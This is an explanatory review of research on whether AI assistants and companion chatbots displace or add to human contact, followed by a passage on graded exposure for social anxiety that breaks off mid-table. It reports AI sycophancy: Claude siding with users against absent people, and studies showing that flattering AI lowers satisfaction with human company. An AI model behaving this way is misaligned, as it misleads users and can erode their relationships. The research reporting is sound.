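# Designing AI assistants to return users to human contact rather than substitute for it

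## What it means for an assistant to return people to human contact

General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft text and help with work. Some users also bring them private matters, such as a quarrel, a worry about what other people think, or an evening with nobody to talk to. Companies sell a separate class of product, the companion chatbot, for friendship, romance or company. Replika and Character.AI are two of the best known. Researchers and developers disagree about how such use affects people's contact with other people, and about whether an assistant could serve as temporary support that leaves its user with more human company and less need of the assistant.

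Suppose Helen works in a hospital billing office. A colleague has twice presented her figures in a meeting as his own, and she wants to raise it with him but dreads his reaction. On a Sunday evening she asks an assistant to help her prepare. It helps her cut a long complaint down to two sentences, then plays the colleague while she tries them out. Requests like hers are common. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal reasons. Of these adults, 53% turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people, 26% have talked to it about problems in their work relationships, and 17% have role-played situations they might face.

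In one version of the next three months, Helen speaks to the colleague on Tuesday. The conversation is clumsy and lasts four minutes. He is embarrassed and says he thought she didn't mind. She tells the assistant how it went. She asks it for help again in week three, before suggesting to the colleague that they present together, and in week six, about somebody else. By the third month she eats lunch with people from the office most days and uses the assistant for spreadsheets.

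In the other version, Sunday's rehearsal goes so well that the matter feels half settled. On Monday he looks busy. That evening she goes over it again, adds some history, and the assistant agrees that he has behaved badly. (Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found excessive agreement or praise in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations seeking guidance. Often Claude had sided with the user against an absent person on the user's word alone.) By the third month Helen talks to the assistant about work most evenings. She feels calmer than she did, but she still hasn't spoken to him. Apart from the easy agreement, none of the conversations was necessarily bad, and she might have rated them all highly.

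An AI substitutes for human contact when someone uses it in place of contact they would otherwise have had with people. Whether a conversation counts as substitution therefore depends on what the user would have done without the AI. If Helen talks to the assistant about a colleague when she would otherwise have phoned her sister, that is substitution. It isn't substitution if she has no sister and would have lain awake instead, however many evenings she spends with the assistant. Transcripts rarely show what the user would have done. Anthropic found that 22% of people asking Claude for guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends, professionals or websites, but the researchers could not tell whom users would have asked without Claude. Some users told Claude that they had come because they could not reach or afford a professional.

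A complement adds to human company without reducing it. Helen might use one for years, as people keep a diary, and her continued use would not be a sign of failure. A scaffold is temporary help that lets a person do what they cannot yet do alone. It is then withdrawn, usually gradually, in a process called fading, so continued use suggests that something has gone wrong.

### Loneliness, contact and use

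The claim that an assistant "helps lonely people" can mean that they feel less lonely, that they have more contact with other people, or that they use the assistant less over time. Loneliness is the distress of having less company, or worse company, than one wants. Human contact is time and interaction with other people, which a diary could record. Use is the number of messages exchanged with the assistant or minutes spent on it.

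People can become less lonely without having more human contact, as in the second version of Helen's story. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Respondents who dealt with loneliness by scrolling through online content rated it about as helpful as others rated spending time with someone in person, even though scrolling involves no in-person contact.

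Contact can also increase without relieving loneliness. Helen may find her first few lunches an ordeal and come home lonelier than before. Some of the people interviewed for *Social Snacks*, a Data & Society essay on chatbots and the wish for connection, are lonely because of stigma, trauma or relationships that do not feel safe. More time with other people would not by itself cure that loneliness.

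Use of an assistant can drop because a subscription lapses or a rival product comes out. It can also rise while a person's social life improves, since someone who now eats lunch with her colleagues may still have the assistant open all day for work. Total minutes are therefore a poor measure of dependence. A better measure is how much a person still needs the assistant for social and personal matters. The Imagining the Digital Future Center came close to measuring this when it asked users how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about such matters. 36% said they would not miss it at all, 40% said they would miss it a bit and 24% said they would miss it a lot. These answers are predictions, which the survey did not test by taking the assistant away.

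An assistant meant to return people to human contact has to be judged mainly by how much contact its users have with other people, and then by how much they need the assistant. Relieving loneliness is worthwhile in itself, but it is probably the easiest of these outcomes to produce. If loneliness prompts people to seek company, somewhat as hunger prompts them to seek food, an assistant that relieves it may also remove that prompt.

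### How many people use assistants this way

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of Claude.ai conversations were "affective", meaning personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological motive, including relationship advice, coaching, counselling and companionship. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

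The company's newer analysis, of conversations from March and April 2026, found that about 6% sought personal guidance. This category includes questions about health, careers and money and excludes conversations that do not ask what to do, so the figure should not be read as a doubling. Relationships accounted for 12% of the guidance conversations, or roughly 0.7% of all conversations. OpenAI's 2025 figures for ChatGPT are of a similar order. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives 1.9% of messages for relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% for games and role-play. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is still more than 45 million.

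The share of people who use chatbots for emotional support is higher than the share of conversations about it, because someone who has forty conversations about work and one about a divorce counts as a user in a survey, while only one of their forty-one conversations counts in a log. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Among adults under 30, the shares were 20% and 7%, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

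The Elon researchers' headline figure from May 2026 is much larger: they class 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users". But using AI for amusement was enough to qualify, and 66% of the group had used it for entertainment. Only 20% of the group (about 5% of adult internet users) had turned to AI when lonely, and 32% (about 9% of adult internet users) had discussed their feelings with it. These shares of adult internet users are close to Pew's numbers.

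Younger people report more use of AI for companionship. In the Gallup survey, published in November 2026, 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the remaining 7% all used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users, so most companion users had such a friendship. Gault reports that Gallup's researchers said their data could not show whether AI supplements these friendships or takes away from them.

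### Social anxiety and a partner that does not judge

Helen's dread is ordinary. A stronger and more lasting form is a psychiatric condition called social anxiety disorder, a marked fear of situations in which other people might scrutinise the person, such as meeting strangers, eating in public or speaking up at work. The central fear is of negative evaluation. People with the disorder expect to say something foolish, or to blush or shake visibly, and expect others to think less of them for it. They avoid the situations they fear or sit through them in distress, typically for six months or more, and their work or friendships suffer.

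Avoidance keeps the fear going. When Helen decides on Monday not to speak, her anxiety drops within minutes, and that relief makes her more likely to postpone again. She also never learns what he would have said, so her prediction of contempt or a row stays as convincing as before. Treatment aims to reverse this through graded exposure, which is planned contact with the feared situations. A rehearsal with an assistant might be a step towards such contact, or it might equally be a respectable way of putting it off, and the two can look the same in the chat.

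Talking to a machine removes much of what a socially anxious person fears. Interviewees told Data & Society that they used chatbots partly because they feared being judged or burdening their friends. One of them, Trevor, said that "we're isolated because we're scared of being judged." A respondent in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey*, a collection of written answers, said that with AI it "feels easier to ask questions without feeling judged." In the survey itself, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, and only 17% said they often or sometimes felt judged afterwards. So the people who would gain most from practising with other people may be the most drawn to AI instead.

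The evidence for this is thin so far. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), which contains the full tables of the Elon survey, divides users by how sociable they are. Among the least sociable, 29% had turned to AI when lonely, against 15% of the most sociable, and 39% had discussed their feelings with it, against 30%. But only 14% of the least sociable had used it to role-play situations they might face, against 18% of the most sociable, a difference small enough to be noise. If the difference is real, the people who could use the practice confide in AI more and rehearse with it less, which is the opposite of what we would want from an assistant meant to return them to human contact.

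However, low sociability is not the same as social anxiety. Only people who already used AI in these ways answered the full questionnaire, so the tables cannot show whether unsociable people are more likely to start. Gallup's companion users also reported more loneliness than other young people, but it is similarly unclear whether the loneliness or the companion use came first.

### How developers train an assistant on ratings

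Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. This makes it fluent but does not make it a good assistant. They then shape its behaviour with ratings. In the standard version, people look at two answers to the same message and mark the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer $A$ a score $r_A$, chosen so that differences between scores predict the raters' choices:

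$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either one, and if $A$ leads by one point, they would pick it about 73% of the time. The assistant then generates answers to many messages, and training uses the score as the reward, making high-scoring answers more probable.

An AI model can rate responses in place of people. To reduce excessive agreement in relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each invented scenario and had a separate instance of Claude grade them against the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed excessively in that area about half as often as its predecessor, though the researchers could not say how much of the drop came from this training.

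In both arrangements the grader sees only text, which doesn't include Helen's four minutes at the colleague's desk. An answer that soothes her tonight may earn the same score as one that gets her to the desk on Tuesday, and a rater who does prefer one could easily choose the soothing one.

### Bridge, complement or poor substitute

Some people value AI as a bridge to other people, which requires that what they gain with the machine carries over to human company. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* lists "training wheels for human social interaction" among the reasons people turn to companion chatbots. Its main example is Noora, a specialised chatbot with which autistic adults practised conversations in a Stanford study. The empathy skills they developed carried over to real-world interactions. Another example is ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults that reminds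 its users to get in touch with other people. By its maker's count, ElliQ averages 50 interactions per user per day, so a product can encourage people to contact others and still be a very large presence in their lives.

Others think an AI can complement human relationships and have value of its own, and that nobody needs to be led away from it. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. These users saw chatbots as complementing their human relationships, and liked that chatbots were always available and endlessly tolerant, as people cannot be. Many were deeply attached to their chatbot but denied that it had "real" human qualities. Sara Megan Kay, who has an AI husband and spent years failing to get what she needed from people, told Axios, "We're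 lonely, not stupid." In Newsday, Jaime Banks, who studies human-machine interaction at Syracuse University, compared talking to a chatbot to going to the park with the dog or having dinner with one's mother.

This position is strongest for people with few alternatives. One respondent in the Elon survey lives in isolation because of poor health and relies on AI for social needs. An assistant that kept urging this person to go out and meet people would be useless, and perhaps cruel. Most users also still value talking to people. When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family, 11% chose AI, and 27% valued both about equally. But enthusiasts' accounts of their own lives are weaker evidence on whether AI replaces human contact, because someone whose calls to friends have dwindled over a year may not notice the change or connect it with the chatbot.

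Besides the lost hours, one objection to AI as a substitute for human contact is that it lacks things relationships are made of. A Data & Society essay describes AI companions as "social snacks" that comfort in the moment but do not sustain. Trevor, who made an AI girlfriend with a $20 ChatGPT subscription, calls her a "diet girlfriend". The essay argues that the features that attract users also leave something out. A companion that never judges users doesn't challenge them to grow, one that can't be burdened has no needs for them to look after, and one that is always available never requires them to fit in with someone else. The essay concedes that for many users the alternative is isolation, and says the long-term remedy is public spaces, mental health services and working hours that leave time for friends.

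Americans lean towards this pessimism. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, 19% think they do more to help, and 27% are unsure. Adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, are more pessimistic, with 49% saying chatbots do more to hurt and 23% saying they do more to help. These are opinions about other people's use, so they don't show how it affects them.

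The dispute is partly factual, about what users would otherwise have done and whether practice with the assistant carries over to people. It is also about what to value, as in the version where Helen never spoke to her colleague but is calmer than she was in the first week. A defender of the complement view could count that as a good result, provided that she sees as much of other people as she would have without the assistant. Someone who wanted the assistant to be a bridge would say it has failed her, because the colleague still doesn't know that anything is wrong.

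## Whether assistants add to human contact or take its place

Researchers can settle some of the factual part of this dispute by giving people a chatbot, or taking one away, and then asking how much they see other people. Most of this work tests the displacement hypothesis, which psychologists were already applying to the internet in the 1990s. In its simplest form, it is the claim that each hour spent with a technology replaces an hour with people. An assistant might also displace people without taking much time, by answering a question that its user would otherwise have asked a colleague or a parent. In the happier version of Helen's story, she ends up using the assistant for spreadsheets, but even that could reduce her contact with people if she would otherwise have asked the woman at the next desk.

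Two rival ideas predict better outcomes. One is that an assistant could free time for friends by getting work done faster. The other, the social compensation hypothesis, is that people with few close ties can get some of what they lack from a chatbot, so it should help them more than it helps people with plenty of company.

### Two weeks without AI

In the most direct test so far, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. Of the participants, 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

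Loneliness fell further in the two-week group than in the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), which is a small difference. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had gone two weeks without AI would be less lonely about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The two-week group also reported more frequent in-person interactions (β = 0.18), more people met each day (β = 0.15) and more social support (β = 0.10). Their working hours, mood and general well-being did not change.

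The result for time spent socialising is less secure than the paper's abstract suggests. The average increase over the fortnight (β = 0.13) could have been chance (p = 0.077). But the gap between the groups widened from day to day, and that trend was clear (p < 0.001). Perhaps people need several days to notice they have a free evening and arrange to see somebody.

Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, 442 participants answered another survey. The difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02), somewhat larger than during the experiment. People from the two-week group said they were using AI less than the others, but the usage data that 326 participants chose to share showed no significant difference. It therefore isn't clear whether the effect lasted because the two-week group had cut down on AI or because they had got back in touch with people.

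Zhao and colleagues also asked the two-week group what had changed in their social lives. About 42% of the answers described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a worse or mixed change. In 19% of answers, people said they had sought out more interaction. In 8%, they said they had turned to people for something they would normally have got from AI, such as a recipe from a relative or work ideas from a colleague. This is the second kind of displacement, which takes hardly any time. Another 9% credited more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. That explanation has little to do with AI as such, and a group that gave up online video for two weeks might have reported much the same.

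Participants' expectations may also have affected the result. They knew which group they were in, and could have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear when asked every day how many people they had met. The researchers had planned the study to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found, and the p-value implies a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.19 for the true difference. The study also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, which probably removed some of the people most attached to it.

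Dropout was also uneven. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, where the bonus for complying was $5.71 instead of $80. Randomisation makes the groups similar at the start, but they may not stay similar if people leave at different rates. If the one-day participants who left were busier and more sociable, those who remained would look lonelier for that reason alone. The researchers reweighted the data to account for the difference and got similar estimates, but reweighting corrects only for measured characteristics.

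Even so, this study is the best evidence for displacement among general-purpose assistants, because it randomised the factor in question and studied people with settled habits. If its finding is right, an assistant can reduce human contact without offering company, and advising users to phone a friend when they sound lonely would address only part of the problem.

### A month with ChatGPT

In other experiments, researchers ask people to use a chatbot they might not otherwise have used, or to use it in a particular way. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, non-personal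 topics or whatever the participant liked.

By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less (both coefficients were −0.02). Every participant used a chatbot, so, as the researchers point out, nobody can tell these changes from the effects of a holiday or a change of season. The study therefore can't show whether the chatbot eased loneliness and people saw less of each other as a result.

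They also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on emotional dependence, even after adjusting for each person's starting levels. However, the researchers did not assign how long each person used ChatGPT, so the correlation could reflect reverse causation, in which loneliness leads to more use. For example, someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week will probably be lonelier by the fourth and may well talk to ChatGPT for longer in the meantime.

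Participants were randomly assigned a topic and either voice or text, so differences between those groups are better evidence of the effects of topic and voice. Voice users were a little less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, but this advantage was smaller among people who talked with it for longer. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

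*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports data from the same trial on a question the first paper had not covered. At the beginning and end, participants said whether they would rather turn to another person or an AI with a personal problem. In the group assigned to personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. In the open-ended group, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed in the non-personal group.

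That last group makes this result more convincing than the one on loneliness. Its members used the same product during the same weeks, so timing cannot explain why only the others changed their minds. Shi and colleagues call the process path dependence. For example, someone vents to a chatbot while drafting a tense email, gets an unexpectedly kind reply, and finds it more natural to turn to the chatbot the next time something goes wrong. But these are stated preferences, and the researchers did not check whom participants confided in afterwards.

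Across the two papers, people who talked about personal matters moved furthest towards AI as a confidant, yet scored lower on dependence than people who talked about whatever they liked. The dependence scale measures how much people feel they need the chatbot and how distressed they are when separated from it. It seems possible to lose the habit of confiding in people without feeling that need or distress, and a developer who monitored only dependence would miss the change.

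### What agreement and warmth do

An assistant's manner matters too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) compared a sycophantic AI, which affirmed whatever the user thought, with a neutral one that set out several perspectives without taking sides. In the longest study, 1,364 people either talked to one of several AI systems about personal matters every other day for three weeks or were in a group without AI.

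Users of the sycophantic version had a smaller gap between their inclination to seek advice from close friends and family and from the AI than users of the neutral version, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent just as much time with others. The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to how people compared with the AI in making participants feel understood. Participants felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI by 0.56 points with the neutral version, but by only 0.13 points with the sycophantic one.

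In another of their studies, which resembles Helen's Sunday evening, 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two AIs and then imagined talking about it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26). In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the AI turned people against whoever they were in conflict with, and found no increase in blame and no loss of perspective-taking.

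Three weeks of easy agreement from an assistant lowered people's satisfaction with human company but did not change how much of it they had. The trial was too short to show whether lower satisfaction would eventually lead to fewer visits and calls, or whether people would get used to the contrast and carry on as before.

Warmth had similarly mixed effects in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with users, through jokes, claims of feelings and signs of personal interest. About 2,000 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than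 the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But people who talked to the warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and that difference grew over the month.

A second group of about 1,500 people had a single conversation and returned a month later, providing a comparison that the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. Compared with this group, people who used the AI almost daily for a month had no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health. They grew more attached to the AI while enjoying it less. Moderate warmth produced more attachment than extreme warmth did, so a developer cannot avoid the problem just by removing the most effusive behaviour.

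### A year on Character.AI

Experiments lasting two to four weeks cannot show what happens to friendships over a year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about twelve months later. At follow-up, people who used the chatbots more intensively, used them more as companions or disclosed more to them reported lower well-being and less time with other people in person.

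The researchers then asked whether reduced contact could account for the lower well-being. Their method, mediation analysis, splits an association into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that does not. With $X$ for chatbot use, $H$ for time with people in person and $W$ for well-being, all measured at follow-up, the core of the model is two equations:

$$H = dX + \ldots \qquad\qquad W = c_pX + bH + \ldots$$

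The dots stand for other variables, including age, gender and relationship status in both equations. The second equation also includes well-being and chatbot use a year earlier. The coefficient $d$ is the difference in human contact associated with one standard deviation more chatbot use, and $b$ is the difference in well-being associated with one standard deviation more contact. Their product, $db$, is the indirect path from chatbot use through contact to well-being, and $c_p$ is the remainder. For intensity of use, $d$ was −0.17 and $b$ was about 0.14, so the indirect path is roughly −0.02.

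The abstract describes the links with well-being as "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction", but the estimates don't really support "mainly". The remaining direct path for intensity was −0.06, more than twice the size of the indirect one. The direct path was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that doesn't show it is zero. Going by the point estimates, in-person interaction accounts for less than a third of the association.

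A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, the same one that supplied the figures for chatbot use. We would see a negative $d$ if heavy use had kept people at home, if people had lost touch with their friends during the year and taken up chatbots to fill the time, or if depression or a new night shift had caused both changes. The researchers assumed that the arrow runs from $X$ to $H$, but the data fit about as well with it reversed. If they had also measured contact in the first survey, they could at least have checked whether heavy users saw less of people than they used to. Three surveys would be better still, with chatbot use taken from the first, contact from the second and well-being from the third, each adjusted for its earlier level.

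The well-being scale partly measures social connection. Three of its six items cover loneliness, belonging and having people who give support, so people who see more of others will tend to score higher on those items, regardless of any effect from chatbots.

The study also lost nearly 63% of its original participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. Those who returned had started the year with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for each person's estimated chance of returning, but this cannot recover what happened to people who dropped out for unrecorded reasons. If the most satisfied heavy users were among them, the study would make heavy use look worse than it is.

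Displacement may still be happening on Character.AI, since the study found an association in the expected direction. Although the study lasted about 25 times as long as the deactivation experiment, its evidence is weaker because it didn't assign participants to different conditions.

### Loneliness as cause and as effect

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, surveying them four times over twelve months. The repeated surveys let them examine whether a rise in social chatbot use came before a rise in loneliness, or the other way round.

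Whether chatbot use predicted later isolation depended on the measure. With a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, more chatbot use predicted more isolation later, and becoming more isolated also predicted more chatbot use later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. The evidence is therefore stronger that loneliness leads to chatbot use than the reverse, and studies that measure both only once will tend to overstate how much loneliness chatbots cause, because some of it was already there.

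Folk told 404 Media, in *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, that the effects in the two directions were small and of similar size. He would not call the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could increase both chatbot use and isolation. A bereaved person, for example, might report more chatbot use in one survey and more isolation in the next without either having caused the other. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to these particular tests in advance. The two measures gave different results, which is a good reason to repeat the study.

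### Relief on the day and after some weeks

However, an experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Li, whose comparison of chatbots and peers is described below, agrees that people feel better right after such conversations. A defender of companion chatbots can fairly add that people don't expect other comforts, such as a film or a hot bath, to improve their friendships.

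The relief is harder to find over longer periods. The closest thing to a fair comparison between a chatbot and a person is a trial by Li (2025), *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026. It involved 296 students in their first semester at university, when many people have left their old friends and not yet made new ones. For two weeks, each student either texted daily with a randomly chosen first-semester student, chatted daily with a bot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

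Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media. Sam had instructions to listen actively and be a supportive friend, while the students had no instructions about what to write. Both kinds of pair exchanged eight to ten messages a day, so the number of messages does not explain the difference. Peers may have helped more because a fellow student, unlike Sam, could become an acquaintance to look out for in the lecture hall. The peer also benefits, but a trial that scores each participant separately has no obvious way to record that one conversation helped two people.

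Guingrich and Graziano (2025) report a more favourable result for companion chatbots in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering friendships, family and belonging) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika did not prove especially habit-forming either. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of respondents said they had kept using it, compared with 62% who had kept playing the word games.

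These results count against the idea that companion chatbots quickly damage the social lives of the people who try them. They say less about small effects. With the 155 people who finished, a straightforward comparison of the two groups would reliably detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, over four times the one in the deactivation experiment. The participants were also assigned users who mostly stopped as soon as the payments did, whereas the people on Character.AI had chosen it and kept going. (Zhao and colleagues make the same point about trials that introduce people to AI: they can show only what it does to newcomers.)

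One difference was that the Replika users had a stronger desire to connect on days 7 and 14, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, though the difference had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano read this as a greater wish to connect with other people. That would be good news, because it would mean that the chatbot had not weakened the urge to seek company and may even have strengthened it. But the scale measures whether a person wants someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so a high score could equally mean that the person was missing something or felt like talking to Replika.

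The longer trials also share a weakness, which is that they tested models that are now outdated. Li's chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, the MIT and OpenAI trial used GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, all models from 2024. Current assistants are far more capable, so they might comfort people better, but they might also replace more of what people do for each other. It is hard to guess which way the results would change. The deactivation experiment is the exception, since it took away whatever its participants were using in early summer 2026.

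### Which users gain and which lose

Averages may hide the most important effects. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, describes an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. Even among heavy users of voice mode, only a small group used ChatGPT largely for emotional conversations, and they were also more likely to call it a friend. A harm confined to such a group would barely change the average in a trial of ordinary adults.

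People with few close ties seem most at risk, though the evidence is mostly correlational. In an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that those with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using it. Using it mainly for companionship was associated with lower well-being (β = −0.48), especially among people who used it intensively or disclosed a lot. Heavier chatbot use, however, was associated with higher well-being (β = 0.27). People's reasons for using a chatbot may therefore matter more than how much time they spend on it.

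The same survey offers a test of social compensation, the idea that chatbots make up for missing friends. If they did, having few friends should be less strongly associated with low well-being among people who used chatbots for companionship. The estimated difference was close to zero (β = 0.07, p = 0.51), and a Bayesian comparison favoured the model without this effect by more than six to one. This is evidence against the compensation hypothesis, but everyone in the sample already used Character.AI, so the survey could not compare isolated people who had a chatbot with isolated people who had none.

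The pattern is starker in a Chinese survey, *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which grouped 1,090 people by the kinds of support they got from AI. The group that relied on AI most for emotional support and company had the lowest well-being and reported the least support from other people. Their average score for support from people was 1.76, compared with 3.58 in the group that used AI least for support of any kind. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance. The first group also reported the least need for support, which is odd if they had turned to AI to make up for a lack of it. Differences in how people fill in rating scales may explain part of the contrast.

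Randomised evidence about vulnerable users is thinner and mixed. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who socialised little at the start socialised less by the end if the researchers had assigned them to personal conversations (β = −0.04). Fang and colleagues also found more loneliness at the end among people who attach strongly to others, and more dependence among those who had used companion chatbots before, though they present these findings as leads for further research. Guingrich and Graziano, however, found that 31 Replika users with poorer mental health, more loneliness or lower self-esteem reported no greater effect on their relationships than the rest.

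How long someone has used an assistant may matter more than how much they use it each day. In the deactivation experiment, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer had larger reductions in loneliness when they stopped (β = −0.11, p = 0.02), while time spent per day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. If so, a long-time user who asks two quick questions a day may have given up more small exchanges with colleagues than a newcomer who chats for an hour, and a limit on daily use could miss many of the people whose human contact has been displaced.

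The experiments show benefits mainly for people who want comfort now and have nobody available. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on both the year-long survey and the student trial, compares chatbots to potato chips in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She thinks chips are worth eating for someone who is starving and has nothing else, but should not crowd out better food. According to the same article, it is still unknown whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely. For someone with no friends or family within reach, a chatbot that does worse than a friendly stranger might still be better than an evening alone. The closest comparison in these trials is with the students who kept a journal, and the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day did.

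## How graded exposure reduces social anxiety

Some people have nobody to turn to because they avoid places where they might get to know someone. Psychologists treat this avoidance with graded exposure, usually as the main part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that also addresses people's beliefs about the situations they fear.

The review *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* describes several forms of exposure. In vivo exposure means entering the real situation, imaginal exposure means picturing it vividly, and virtual reality exposure means experiencing a simulated version through a headset. An assistant that works through text or speech can help someone imagine or rehearse a situation, but in vivo exposure takes place away from the screen.

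### The procedure

The therapist and patient first list the situations that the patient fears or avoids. The patient rates each one from 0 (no fear) to 100 (the worst fear imaginable), and they sort the list by rating into a fear hierarchy, or ladder. The same review gives the example of a socially anxious person who puts meeting two or three friends at the bottom and giving a public talk at the top. The order depends on the person, and a lecturer who dreads the staff lunch might reverse it.

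Before entering a situation, the patient makes a prediction that events could prove wrong. "It will be awful" is a poor prediction, because the patient judges afterwards whether it was awful and will probably decide that it was. "She will walk off within a minute" is better. The patient also estimates, as a percentage, how likely the outcome seems. This is separate from the fear rating, because someone can be terrified of an outcome they consider fairly unlikely.

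The patient then enters the situation and stays long enough to find out whether the feared outcome happens. They try to do without safety behaviours, which are things an anxious person does to prevent that outcome. In *Virtual Reality Exposure‐Enhanced Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (CBT + VRE)*, Azimisefat, Ravanbod and colleagues (2026) give avoiding eye contact, speaking softly and overpreparing as examples. Having an assistant check every message before sending it might be another. If a conversation goes well, the patient can credit the safety behaviour ("she only stayed because I'd prepared"), so the fear persists. Some safety behaviours also make the feared outcome more likely, since a person who mumbles and looks at the floor can seem unfriendly.

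Afterwards, the patient compares what happened with what they predicted and works out what to expect next time. They then repeat the exercise with other people, in other places and on worse days, because one pleasant chat with a kind colleague is weak evidence of how the rest of the office will respond.

### A ladder for talking to colleagues

Suppose Martin works in IT support at Helen's hospital and has social anxiety disorder. He eats lunch in his car and emails people who sit a few metres away. With a therapist, he might draw up this ladder:

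| Step | Situation | Fear | Prediction | Safety behaviour to drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Say good morning to the woman at the next desk and wait for a reply | 25 | She'll look annoyed | Looking at his phone as he says it |
| 2 | Walk over and ask a colleague a work question | 40 | He'll say I should know this already | Rehearsing the question word for word |
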